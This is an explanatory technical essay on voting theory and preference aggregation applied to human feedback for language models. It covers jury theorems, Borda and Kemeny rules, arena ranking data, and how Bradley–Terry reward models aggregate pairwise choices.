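They also tried both methods on the prompt "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the descriptions and played three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The standard method gave descriptions of romance the highest average score, but favored art after the researchers added near-copies. The weighted method's averages barely changed. The researchers built this example to show that the problem can occur, and say it does not indicate how common near-copies are in practice.

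The assumption about similar responses is doubtful for factual questions. Two explanations of a tax deduction may differ only in the income limit they give. A measure of text similarity would probably place them close together, although one is right and the other wrong. Robustness also means only that the scores are stable, not that they are accurate. If raters favored a wrong response before anyone added a copy, the weighted method will still favor it.

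### When more than one response is good

Sometimes two responses are good in different ways, so it makes little sense to ask which one is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more general standard for such cases. Each option has a degree of value, which may depend on the facts, and a group's performance is the expected value of its decision. The usual standard is the special case in which the correct option has a value of 1 and all others have 0.

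This standard allows a modified jury theorem. A very large group almost certainly picks the option that a voter is most likely to choose, so the group's expected value approaches the value of that option. A single voter's expected value is the average value of all the options, weighted by how likely the voter is to choose each one. A large group therefore does better than one voter if the most likely choice is better than this average, even if it isn't the best option.

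| Case | Values of the four responses | Vote probabilities | Expected value, one rater | Expected value, very large panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The second-best response is the most popular | 1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.30, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Two equally good responses are the most popular | 1, 1, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.30, 0.30, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Two good near-copies split the vote | 1, 1, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.20 |

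The panel in the first row fails completely by the original standard, because its chance of picking the best response approaches zero. But it gives up only a tenth of the available value and does much better than a single rater. In the second row, neither good response is guaranteed to win more than half the time, but one of them almost certainly wins. Vote splitting remains a problem even with graded values, as the third row shows.

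Grading also distinguishes small mistakes from dangerous ones. Suppose that the best response to a medical question has a value of 1, a slightly worse one has a value of 0.9, and one with a dangerous dose has a value of −10. A panel that picks the best response 60% of the time and the slightly worse one otherwise has an expected value of 0.96. A panel that picks the best response 95% of the time and the dangerous one otherwise has an expected value of only 0.45, even though it picks the best response far more often. However, someone has to decide how bad the dangerous dose is, because that number can't be worked out from votes for a favorite.

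Equally good responses are another possible reason for low agreement between raters. OpenAI's labelers agreed 72.6% of the time. Labelers who always chose the better response, and chose at random when two were equally good, would agree that often if about 55% of the comparisons were between equally good responses.

### Ties and "both bad" votes

Even a perfectly reliable vote for the best of four responses doesn't show that the winner is good, because all four might invent a tax rule. Some public websites that compare models let users report that all the responses are bad. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* lists four possible results when a user compares two anonymous models: a win for the first, a win for the second, a tie, or "both bad". LMArena tells users to choose "both bad" if the responses "aren't up to your standards", so each user decides what standard to apply.

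The rankings usually discard this information. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar website where users can answer "both good" or "both bad". The ranking uses only wins, losses and ties, so it treats the two answers alike. If two models win 25 comparisons each and users call the other 50 "both good", the models get the same scores as if users had called those 50 "both bad". A user in an online discussion of the LMArena ranking, *Human level representation?*, suggested counting each "both bad" vote as a win for human intelligence over both models. That would add a fixed competitor that models could rank below.

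Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analyzed votes from LMArena (then called Chatbot Arena) from May 2023 to August 2024. They assume that a user votes "both bad" when neither response meets the user's threshold of quality. To see whether thresholds change, they examined 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that stayed the same. For the same pair, the share of "both bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. It also rose among the same users over time. But in 2024, when users picked a winner, they chose the stronger model about as often at the end of the period as at the start.

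Chen and colleagues found that the changes they could measure in prompt difficulty and the website did not explain the rise. They had no access to the text of the prompts, so some doubt remains. They also cannot tell whether users raised their thresholds or examined the responses more closely, and the difference matters for a jury theorem. If thresholds rose, a majority that accepted a response in 2023 and a majority that rejected it in 2024 applied different standards, and both may have been right. If users looked more closely, the standard stayed the same and the later users were more competent. Chen and colleagues suggest asking people to choose a winner every time and to judge separately whether the responses are acceptable.

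Draws are also hard to interpret. Ranking systems usually treat a draw as evidence that two models are equally strong and move their scores closer together. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested this assumption on three sets of votes, 30–40% of which were draws. Models with similar scores were hardly more likely to draw than models with very different ones. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. When the researchers stopped adjusting scores after draws, the four ranking systems they tested predicted later votes 0.5% to 3% better on average.

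Tang and colleagues suggest that both models often succeed when a prompt is easy. This explains ties between good responses but not "both bad" votes, and their draws probably include both. In Chen and colleagues' data, ties make up 18.7% of all votes and "both bad" votes 17.0%, which together fall within the 30–40% range.

The rating scale may also cause ties. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports a test in which a language model scored four responses on a 20-level scale, and the top score was shared in 99% of cases. On a matched set of pairs, the model gave both responses the same score 59.8% of the time, but called only 3.9% of the pairs tied when it compared the responses directly. Its choices were also more accurate in direct comparison, so many of the tied responses had differed in quality. Human raters may behave differently, but a coarse scale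 can hide differences in quality from them too.

### "Which is the best?" and "Is this the best?"

Asking "Is this the best of the four?" about each of four responses gives the task the yes-or-no form of Condorcet's theorem, but it requires a different kind of competence from choosing among them. Suppose that each rater identifies the best response with probability 0.40 and mistakes each of the others for the best with probability 0.20. If 101 raters vote for the best response, the right one wins with probability of about 0.99. If they answer the yes-or-no question about that same response, each says "yes" with probability 0.40, and a majority says "yes" with probability of only 0.021. For each of the other three, a rater correctly says "no" with probability 0.80, so the panel will almost certainly reject all four responses, although one of them must be the best.

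Condorcet's theorem does not apply to raters' accuracy averaged over the four questions, because their errors are not independent when the questions are taken together. Most raters make the same mistake whenever the response they are judging is the best one, which the average doesn't show. Each rater's average is 70%, above the one half that the theorem requires but below the 75% that someone would get by always answering "no" without reading anything.

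The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this difficulty the problem of "incredible truths". Its example is a panel of climate scientists who must judge whether the temperature will rise by 2.3 degrees. If the true figure is 2.3, a competent scientist may well still say "no", because the evidence will probably also fit 2.2 and 2.4. "No" is easy to get right when the true figure is something else. The claim that two responses are exactly equally good is similarly specific, so raters who are given a tie option need some indication of how large a difference to ignore.

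The encyclopedia calls this a variant of the "disjunction problem", which Estlund described in 2008. A disjunction is a statement that joins alternatives with "or", and "A is not the best" amounts to "B, C or D is the best". Random guessing is right a quarter of the time on the four-way question and half of the time on the yes-or-no question, although the rater knows the same amount about the responses in both cases. Whether people do better than chance thus depends partly on how the possibilities are divided. The division also matters for near-copies. If the developer counts the two versions of the good response as one option, its vote probability is 0.40 again, and it wins.

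## Can a choice among many responses be split into pairwise questions?

Condorcet compared the options in pairs (is A better than B, is A better than C, and so on) instead of asking whether each option is the best. K options make K(K − 1)/2 such questions, or six for four responses. Of the 24 possible orders of four responses, 12 place A above B, so someone who guesses is right half the time, and someone who always answers "no" does no better.

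Each question also has the form that the original jury theorem requires. List and Goodin think Condorcet reasoned that if each majority is likely to be right, their combined result is likely to be right too. His text is obscure here, and they cite a commentator who found it "quite hopeless" to establish what he meant.

### How the errors add up

Suppose that 51 raters judge all six pairs among four responses, and that each rater is right on each pair with probability 0.6. Each majority is then right with probability 0.926. To identify the best response, the panel must be right about the three pairs that include it. If the results for different pairs are independent, this happens with probability 0.926³, or about 0.79. To get the complete order, the panel must be right about all six pairs, and the probability falls to about 0.63.

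| Result | 51 raters | 101 raters |
|---|---|---|
| One given pair is right | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| The best of four responses wins its three pairs | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| All six pairs among four responses are right | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| The best of nine responses wins its eight pairs | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| All 36 pairs among nine responses are right | 0.06 | 0.47 |

The results are not independent, because the same people judge every pair. But each majority is wrong with probability 0.074, so the probability that at least one of the three is wrong is at most 0.222, however the errors are related. The best of four responses therefore wins all three of its pairs with a probability of at least 0.778.

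As the panel grows, every figure in the table approaches 1. Condorcet's method thus has a jury theorem, which requires raters to be right more than half the time on each pair that includes the best response. Plurality voting instead requires the best response to be the most common first choice. In the earlier example, the best response, which people either loved or hated, met this requirement but lost both of its pairwise votes.

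The method also takes a lot of work. List and Goodin note that Condorcet later described collecting and combining the comparisons as an immense task. A rater who ranks four responses answers all six pairwise questions at once, but those answers all come from a single judgment.

### Does the order of the votes matter?

A group can choose among four responses with three votes by holding a knockout, instead of the six needed to compare every pair. List and Goodin quote Lloyd Shapley and Bernard Grofman, who defended this approach in 1984. They argued that the restriction to two options is less serious than it seems, because a group can choose among many options through a series of two-way choices. In a knockout with two semifinals and a final, the best response has to win only its semifinal and the final, which has a probability of about 0.86 for the panel of 51.

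Riker thought that people could rig any method of cutting many options down to two, and this objection applies to a knockout as well.

An example from *Optimal Group Decisions* (Young, 1994) shows how this can happen. Sixty voters want to know which of three policies would reduce crime most per dollar: hiring police (a), lengthening prison sentences (b) or training former convicts (c). They prefer a to b by 33 votes to 27, b to c by 42 to 18, and c to a by 35 to 25. The majorities form a cycle, so every policy loses to another one. If the group first votes on two policies and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so the result depends on which policy is left out of the first vote.

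If there is a Condorcet winner, the order of votes in a knockout doesn't affect the result, because that option wins every vote it enters. Riker's objection still applies if somebody removes an option before any vote, as a developer does by showing raters only two of a model's four responses. Asking about every pair prevents anyone from controlling the result through the order of votes, but it produces no winner when the majorities form a cycle.

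### Finding the likeliest order

Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, argues that Condorcet had found a statistically correct way to deal with cycles. His method, called maximum likelihood, chooses the possible truth that would make the observed votes most probable. Suppose that 100 people, each with a competence of 0.6, choose between two options and vote 55 to 45. This result is (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58, times as probable if the majority is right as if the minority is right.

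For more than two options, the calculation needs a noise model, which describes how votes depart from the truth. Young assumes that the options have a correct order and that each voter judges each pair correctly with the same probability p, greater than one half. Young also assumes that the judgments are independent, both between voters and between the pairs that one voter judges.

Let M be the total number of individual judgments and s the number that agree with a given order. If that order is correct, the probability of the observed votes is proportional to

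p^s × (1 − p)^(M − s)

Since p is larger than 1 − p, the most likely order is the one that matches the most judgments, and the Kemeny rule chooses that order. In the crime example, the order b, c, a matches 104 of the 180 judgments and a, b, c matches 100, while the other four orders match between 76 and 94. If p is 0.6, the order b, c, a is about five times (1.5⁴) as likely as a, b, c. It goes against only one majority, the 33 to 27 for a over b, which is the smallest in the cycle. With three options, the Kemeny rule always resolves a cycle by overriding the smallest majority.

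### The likeliest best response

A developer may need only the best response, not the whole ranking. Condorcet held that a Condorcet winner is the option most likely to be best, but Young showed that the Borda rule sometimes gives a better estimate.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) uses a small example to criticize current training methods. Two raters rank three options Red, Green, Blue, and three raters rank them Blue, Red, Green. Blue beats each of the others by three votes to two, so it is the Condorcet winner. Red beats Green by five to zero. Adding up each option's pairwise votes gives Borda scores of 7 for Red, 6 for Blue and 2 for Green.

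Under the noise model, the likelihood of an order is proportional to r^s, where r = p/(1 − p) and s is again the number of judgments that agree with the order.

| Correct order | Judgments that agree, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Blue, Red, Green | 11 |
| Red, Blue, Green | 10 |
| Red, Green, Blue | 9 |
| Blue, Green, Red | 6 |
| Green, Blue, Red | 5 |
| Green, Red, Blue | 4 |

Two of these orders put Blue first, and Blue is the best option if either is correct. If all six orders were equally likely before the vote, the probability that Blue is best is proportional to r¹¹ + r⁶. The sum for Red is r¹⁰ + r⁹. The two sums are equal when r is about 1.466, or p is about 0.594. Red is more likely to be best when p is below that value, and Blue is more likely when p is above it.

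| Competence p | Blue is best | Red is best | Green is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.24 | less than 0.001 |

When competence is high, the largest power of r outweighs the others, so the option most likely to be best is the one at the top of the most likely order. When p is close to one half, r is only slightly above 1 and no order is much more likely than the others. The comparison then depends on the sum of each option's exponents, which is 17 for Blue and 19 for Red. Each sum equals twice the option's Borda score plus 5. The 5 comes from the votes between the other two options. Each of those votes agrees with exactly one of the two orders that put the option first, so together they add the same amount to every option's sum and don't affect the comparison.

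*A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* (Procaccia, Reddi and Shah, 2012) proves that the Borda winner is the option most likely to be best, for any number of voters and options, provided p is close enough to one half. The proof covers only values of p extremely close to one half, but the paper's simulations suggest the rule works well over a wider range. With ten options, ten voters and a p of 0.55, Borda was almost indistinguishable from the exact calculation. The exact calculation is hard when there are many options, though with four responses there are only 24 orders to check.

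How close p must be to one half depends on the size of the panel. If 20 raters rank Red, Green, Blue and 30 rank Blue, Red, Green, the vote shares are the same as before, but every exponent is ten times as large. The answer then changes from Red to Blue at a p of about 0.51 instead of 0.594. With many raters, the case for Borda therefore holds only if they are barely better than chance.

Condorcet had a more basic objection to the Borda rule. In an example that Young reproduces, 81 voters prefer Peter to Paul by 41 to 40. Peter also beats a third candidate, Jack, by 60 to 21, but Paul beats Jack by 69 to 12 and so has the highest Borda score. Condorcet thought it absurd that votes about Jack should decide whether Peter is better than Paul. But if voters make the kind of errors the noise model describes, those votes are relevant evidence, just as two chess players' results against a third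 are evidence of which of them is stronger. In this case the evidence is weak, and the same calculation applied to the 81 votes makes Peter the candidate most likely to be best once p exceeds about 0.515.

### Every rule implies a view about errors

The Kemeny and Borda rules are estimates based on one noise model, and a different model can justify a different rule. In *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (2005), Conitzer and Sandholm asked, for each common voting rule, whether any noise model makes its result the most likely truth. They required voters to be independent and to have the same probabilities of error. They showed that without independence the question is trivial, because every rule then fits some noise model.

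Plurality and Borda both pass the test. In the model for plurality, a ranking that puts the best response first is twice as probable as one that doesn't. With four responses, a rater then puts the best one first 40% of the time and each of the others first 20% of the time, and the positions below the first carry no information about which is best. In the model for Borda, the probability of a ranking halves with each place the best response moves down. A rater puts the best of four responses first 53% of the time, second 27%, third 13% and last 7%. So a developer who believes that raters choose their favorite carefully and order the rest carelessly has a reason to use plurality, even if full rankings are available.

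Other rules fail a simple test. Suppose that two separate panels each make X the likeliest winner. If the votes are independent, the likelihood for the combined panel is the product of the two likelihoods, so X must still be the likeliest winner. The Hare rule can violate this. In Conitzer and Sandholm's example, each panel has 13 voters:

- On one panel, four voters rank the options X, Y, Z, six rank them Y, X, Z, and three rank them Z, X, Y. The rule removes Z, whose three votes go to X, and X beats Y by seven to six.
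- The other panel has the same votes with Y and Z exchanged, so X wins there too.
- Among all 26 voters, X has eight first places and the other two have nine each. The rule removes X first.

No noise model of the required kind can therefore make the Hare winner the most likely best option, although one can make the full Hare order the most likely order. For four other rules, no such model can do either. One is the Bucklin rule, which counts second and lower choices until some option has a majority. The other three use pairwise votes and choose the Condorcet winner when there is one. Copeland counts how many majorities each option wins and loses, maximin ranks options by their worst pairwise result, and ranked pairs accepts majorities from largest to smallest, skipping any that would complete a cycle. These four rules may still be good for reaching a fair compromise, but none is a maximum-likelihood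 estimate for independent voters who make errors in the same way.

Conitzer and Sandholm leave open how realistic their noise models are. A rule passes their test if it is right for some imaginable voters, so a developer still has to ask whether the raters resemble those voters.

### Are some pairs harder than others?

In the noise model behind the Kemeny rule, a rater has the same probability p of judging each pair correctly. A rater would then be no better at telling an excellent response from gibberish than from a slightly less polished version of the same response. In a large panel, the correct option would win about the same share of the votes on every pair, but among actual raters the shares would surely differ.

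The assumption can affect which option is most likely to be best, even when competence differs only on a pair that does not include the likely winner. Suppose that the five raters in the Red, Green and Blue example have a competence of 0.6 on both pairs that include Blue, but 0.95 on Red against Green. Their unanimous vote for Red over Green is then almost certainly correct, which practically rules out the order Blue, Green, Red. That is one of the two orders in which Blue is best, whereas both orders in which Red is best agree with the vote. The probability that Red is best rises from 0.47 to 0.53, and Red overtakes Blue. Conitzer and Sandholm mention a version of the model in which p grows with the distance between two options in the correct order. The Bradley–Terry model also makes some pairs easier than others.

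List and Goodin object to the other half of the noise model, the independence of one voter's own judgments. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C can hardly judge A against C independently of those preferences. A rater who judged three pairs independently, each with competence p, would produce a cycle with probability p(1 − p). If p is 0.6, 24% of raters would contradict themselves. An interface that asks for a ranking prevents such cycles. Young accepts that people may quibble with the assumptions but says their only purpose is to simplify the calculations.

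He is partly right. Procaccia and colleagues describe a standard alternative, the Mallows model, in which a voter judges each pair independently but starts again if the answers form a cycle. This leaves the relative likelihoods of the possible orders unchanged, so every calculation about Red, Green and Blue with a single p still holds. The model also makes a pair somewhat easier to judge when the two options are further apart in the correct order. With three options and a p of 0.6, a voter ranks neighboring options correctly with probability 0.60, and the best and worst with probability 0.66. With four options, the same voter ranks the best one first only 42% of the time, so a voter who is modestly competent on pairs can still usually get the first choice wrong.

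The Mallows model does not help when one mistake affects several comparisons. A rater who overlooks an invented fact in response A will probably rank it too high against B, C and D. The model treats these as three separate errors, except that it rules out cycles, so it can greatly overstate how strongly the votes support the most likely order.

### Do cycles disappear in larger groups?

Adding voters should remove a cycle that arose by accident, but whether it does depends on how their rankings are distributed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives the classic case. One third of a group ranks three options x, y, z, another third ranks them y, z, x, and the rest rank them z, x, y. Two thirds then prefer x to y, two thirds prefer y to z, and two thirds prefer z to x. Adding voters in the same proportions leaves this cycle in place.

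Many theorists have studied cycles by assuming that all possible rankings are equally likely. Under that assumption, cycles become more common as the group grows. With three options, their probability rises from 5.6% among three voters toward 8.8% in very large groups. List and Goodin prove that an arbitrarily small departure from equal probabilities can push the probability of a cycle toward 0 as the group grows, but some departures push it toward 1.

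Their condition for three options compares each ranking with its reverse. The rankings x, y, z and y, z, x and z, x, y follow the cycle in one direction, and their three reverses follow it in the other. A cycle is almost certain in a large group if both of these hold:

- All three rankings in one direction are more probable than their reverses.
- None of the three differences in probability is as large as the other two combined.

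If the probabilities clearly violate either requirement, the probability of a cycle approaches zero as the group grows. List and Goodin consider this case more plausible because it requires weaker assumptions and people rarely observe cycles in real votes.

In their main text they go further and suggest that cycles disappear as long as voters are slightly more likely to choose the correct option than any other. This does not follow from their proof. Suppose that 40% of raters rank three responses x, y, z, 35% rank them y, z, x, and 25% rank them z, x, y, and that x is correct. Since x is the most common first choice, a large panel will choose it by plurality vote. But 65% of the raters prefer x to y, 75% prefer y to z, and 60% prefer z to x, so a large panel will almost certainly produce a cycle. The claim does hold in the urn model that List and Goodin used to compare voting rules, because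 the pairwise preferences in that model cannot form a cycle.

If each rater is right more than half the time on every pair, the majorities in a large panel will agree with the correct order and form no cycle. A cycle that persists as the panel grows is therefore a sign that these assumptions have failed, because at least one of its majorities must contradict the correct order, whatever that order is. Raters may share a bias on one pair, or there may be no single correct order.

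This limits the use of the Kemeny rule for resolving cycles. If 60 voters have a competence of 0.6, the wrong option on a given pair gets 33 or more votes with a probability of about 1.3%, so chance could explain the smallest majority in the crime example. Among 6,000 such voters, chance could not plausibly produce a wrong majority of 3,300. The Kemeny rule would still override the smallest majority in the cycle, but that majority would not necessarily be the mistaken one.

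### A test with known answers

Mao, Procaccia and Chen (2013), in *Better Human Computation Through Principled Voting*, tested how well voting rules work on rankings made by people. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, ten cents to put four items in order. There were two tasks with known answers:

- Workers ranked four sliding-tile puzzles by the smallest number of moves needed to solve them. The best solutions differed by three moves from one puzzle to the next. The easiest puzzle in a set took 5, 7, 9 or 11 moves, and sets that started higher were harder to rank.
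- Workers ranked four pictures by the number of dots. The first had 200 dots and each of the others had 3, 5, 7 or 9 more than the one before, so smaller steps made the task harder.

For each task and level of difficulty, the researchers made 40 sets of items and collected about 20 rankings per set, for a total of 3,200 rankings per task. They then drew random groups of ten voters and applied plurality, Borda, Kemeny, maximin and a statistical method that estimates a score for each item from the pairwise comparisons. They recorded how often each rule chose the wrong item as best and how many pairs it put in the wrong order.

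They also simulated 100,000 groups of ten voters at each of several noise levels, which gave them a prediction to compare with the human results. In the simulations, plurality was consistently the worst rule for finding the best item, and Borda was almost always the best of the simple rules.

The human rankings gave a different result from the simulations. Borda was consistently among the rules that most often chose the wrong item, and its disadvantage was statistically significant at several levels of difficulty. Plurality did much better than predicted and was never the worst. When the task was to recover the whole order, the human results were closer to the simulations. Plurality and maximin made clearly more mistakes than the other rules, and Borda did as well as the more complicated statistical method.

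*Social Choice for Human Computation*, an earlier workshop paper by the same researchers, reported that more complex rules significantly outperformed simple ones. The 2013 paper replaces it and corrects an error in how the researchers had broken ties under the Kemeny rule.

Mao and colleagues had expected the puzzle rankings to depart from the noise models because the workers' effort varied so much: some glanced at the puzzles, some built physical copies, and a few wrote programs to solve them. Effort could vary little on the dot pictures, so the result there surprised them more. Workers may have chosen the first item more carefully than they ordered the rest, though the experiment did not test this. That would fit the noise model under which plurality is the best rule, and using the lower positions to choose a winner would then add more error than information.

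## What does a reward model trained on pairwise choices aggregate?

In the experiment with puzzles and dot pictures, about 20 workers ranked each set of four items. Developers of language models seldom collect that many judgments of the same responses. Dai and Fleisig (2024) point out in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* that each rater sees a small share of the responses and that few raters see any given response. One person may compare two answers about basic income while another compares two explanations of a tax deduction. The standard method fits one scoring function to all the comparisons together instead of holding a separate vote on each pair. That function must also score responses that no rater has seen.

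### One scoring function for all prompts

According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the most common way to train a reward model relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which only the difference between two scores matters. Training minimizes a loss, a number that measures how badly the scores fit the raters' choices. If r stands for a response's score, the loss for a single comparison is

log(1 + e^−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))

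The loss is 0.31 if the chosen response leads by one point, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 1.31 if the chosen response trails by one point. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the sum of these losses over the whole dataset.

If 60 of 100 raters prefer response A to response B, and no other data affect the two scores, the training loss is lowest when the model gives A a 60% chance of being preferred. A's score is then higher than B's by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points. A split of 90 to 10 would give a difference of 2.20 points, although a majority vote would choose A in both cases.

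Pooling labels across questions can reduce the effect of individual raters' errors, much as adding voters does in a jury theorem. Suppose there are 10,000 tax questions, each with one correct and one incorrect response, and each is labeled by a single rater who is right with probability 0.6. About 4,000 of the labels will be wrong. But if the reward model can detect whether a response states the tax rule correctly, it can learn from the pooled labels that raters favor this feature 60% of the time, and it will score the correct response higher on every question. If the model can detect only length, and raters pick the longer response 60% of the time, it will score the longer response higher on every question, even when that response is incorrect. Pooling therefore averages out only the errors that are unrelated to the features the model can detect.

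### When do the scores approach the true ones?

A result similar to a jury theorem holds for this method. Suppose each response has a true score, all raters choose independently with the Bradley–Terry probabilities for those scores, and a chain of compared pairs links any two responses. As raters compare each of these pairs more times, the estimated scores approach the true ones, apart from a constant added to all of them. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley--Terry model* (2026) proves this for a fixed set of options.

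The assumption of shared scores includes a form of competence, since it means every rater is more likely than not to favor the better of two responses. It also allows the model to predict some preferences without a direct comparison. If raters prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, A scores one point above B and B scores one point above C. The model then predicts that raters would prefer A to C 88% of the time, whereas Condorcet's method needs a separate vote on A and C.

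A small dataset may not determine the scores. If one response has won all its comparisons, raising its score always improves the fit, so no finite score is best. The data determine the scores only if, however one divides the responses into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. The mathematician Lester Ford gave this exact condition in 1957, and *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates it in terms of graphs. For four responses whose true scores span two points, 50 comparisons of every pair satisfy the condition with probability at least 0.98. Developers can also add a penalty on large scores, which guarantees a unique solution.

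Theorems for large numbers of options require each option to be compared with many others. As *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) recounts, Simons and Yao proved in 1999 that all the estimates converge together if the data cover every pair. Later work showed that comparing each of n options with roughly (log n)³ others, chosen at random, is enough, which is about 330 for 1,000 options. Uneven patterns of comparison are harder to analyze, and *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) describes them as a continuing challenge.

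Preference data for language models are far from these patterns. A rater compares a response only with a few others to the same prompt, so the comparisons alone can't determine whether an answer about taxes should score higher than one about basic income. Only the shared scoring function connects the two, so their relative scores depend on which features of the text that function uses.

Even when the estimates converge, the true scores are only the ones that explain what raters choose. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that a rater may reward confidence when the answer is wrong. If all raters do so to the same degree, the estimates will approach scores that include a bonus for confidence. To apply a jury theorem, we must also assume that the response with the highest true score is correct.

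### Why do the fitted scores follow the Borda rule?

When raters disagree about what makes a response good, there may be no single set of scores that fits their choices. Training still produces scores, and their order follows a simple rule if the data are unlimited, raters compare all pairs equally often, and the model can give each response any score.

Let p(A, Z) be the share of raters who prefer A to another response Z, and q(A, Z) the share that the model predicts. If A's score rises slightly, the loss on this pair changes at the rate q(A, Z) − p(A, Z). It falls if the model had predicted too few wins for A and rises if it had predicted too many. At the lowest total loss, these changes cancel out over all of A's opponents:

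sum of q(A, Z) over all Z = sum of p(A, Z) over all Z

Each response's predicted wins therefore equal its observed wins in total, although the predictions for individual pairs may be wrong.

Suppose A has a higher score than B. The model predicts that A beats B more than half the time, and that A does better than B against each of the other responses. A's predicted total is therefore higher, so its observed total must be higher too. A response's observed total is its Borda score divided by the number of raters, so the fitted scores rank the responses in the same order as the Borda rule.

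*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equality of predicted and observed wins to a 1929 paper on tournaments by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved the Borda result for reward models. It treats differences between raters as one kind of "hidden context", information that affects the choices but never reaches the reward model.

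The earlier example with three colors shows the effect. Two raters rank them Red, Green, Blue and three rank them Blue, Red, Green. Red wins 70% of its comparisons on average, Blue 60% and Green 20%. If Green's score is set at 0, the loss is lowest when Blue scores 1.24 and Red scores 1.55.

| Pair | Raters who prefer the first color | Share the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Red and Blue | 40% | 58% |
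| Red and Green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue and Green | 60% | 78% |

The model predicts that most raters prefer Red to Blue, but most prefer Blue. It cannot do better with one score per color. All five raters prefer Red to Green, which raises Red's score, and two prefer Green to Blue, which lowers Blue's.

Red's lead of 0.31 points can have a large effect on the language model. In the standard formula for the last step of training, a response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is its score and β sets how strongly training favors high scores. If the model was equally likely to write Red and Blue before this step, it becomes 1.4 times as likely to write Red when β is 1, and 21 times as likely when β is 10. Direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, also favors responses with high Borda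 scores, according to the Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation*.

Halpern and colleagues say the Borda rule favors broadly acceptable responses over divisive ones. Critics of the rule object that this can reward blandness.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the three supporters of Blue claimed to prefer Green to Red, Red's average would drop to 40% and Blue would come first. Dai and Fleisig think this concern is less pressing when there are very many responses. They cite research on a simpler training task in which about 10% of raters had to coordinate to change the result substantially.

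### Does it matter which pairs raters compare?

If raters compare some pairs more often than others, those pairs count for more in the total loss. In the color example, suppose raters compare Red with Blue three times as often as they compare either with Green. Red then wins 55% of its comparisons and Blue wins 60%, so Blue gets the higher score. Blue overtakes Red once the Red–Blue pair appears more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, even though no rater has changed their mind.

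Near-copies have a similar effect, because each copy of a weak response adds comparisons with that response. The *Aggregation* chapter mentions two other causes. Developers may collect more comparisons of certain kinds of response, such as long or controversial ones, and different groups of raters may judge different pairs.

If all raters shared one set of Bradley–Terry scores, sampling some pairs more often than others would affect only how quickly the estimates converged. A developer with plenty of data could therefore test this assumption by refitting the model with some pairs weighted more heavily. If the ranking of responses changed, that would suggest that no single set of scores describes the raters.

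### Can a reward model overrule a unanimous preference?

Under the Borda rule, a response that every rater ranks above another always gets the higher score. That guarantee depends on the model being free to give each response any score. A real reward model isn't, because it computes scores from features of the text. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied models whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features. They proved that such a model can rank two responses in the opposite order from every rater, even if raters compare all pairs equally often.

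Their proof uses two features, which could be detail and warmth. Three responses have the values (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), and each has a near-copy. The copy of the (0, 0) response is slightly less detailed and slightly warmer than the original. Suppose 60% of raters like detail but care even more about warmth, while the other 40% dislike detail and ignore warmth. Everyone then prefers this copy to the original, the majority because it is warmer and the minority because it is less detailed.

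If the copies are close enough to the originals, the loss is lowest with a weight of about 0.27 on detail and almost none on warmth. Those weights fit the many comparisons between very different responses, in which the more detailed one wins 60% of the time. But they also score the less detailed copy below the original. The one comparison on which everyone agrees involves too small a difference to affect the fit much.

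The same example violates a second requirement, which Ge and colleagues call pairwise majority consistency. The model should produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair if it can. They show that training on the majority's choice for each pair, instead of on every individual choice, satisfies this requirement but can overrule a unanimous preference. Their own method satisfies both requirements. It ranks responses by how many pairwise majorities each one wins (the Copeland rule), as far as the features allow and without contradicting any unanimous preference.

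Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical. Their fixed-feature model is a simplification, since developers often train the features along with the weights. Halpern and colleagues, however, cite a later proof that covers richer models. Neither result measures how often reward models contradict unanimous raters in practice.

### What if each comparison has only one label?

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why reward models work well in practice if they can violate the majority's preferences. They answer that developers usually pay for only one label per comparison. The observed share of raters who prefer A to B is then always 0 or 1, and a response's Borda score is the number of comparisons it won. A response that won all its comparisons must have the highest score. Xiao and colleagues prove that, with one label per comparison, the reward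 model agrees with every pairwise majority whenever any ranking can.

However, each of these "majorities" consists of one person. If each pair goes to a different rater, drawn at random from the five in the color example, Blue wins both its comparisons with probability 0.36 and Red wins both with probability 0.40. With probability 0.24, the three labels form a cycle. The reward model fits the labels accurately, but Red wins more often than Blue in those labels, even though most raters choose Blue. If one person judges all three pairs, as when a labeler ranks a whole set, Blue wins with probability 0.60.

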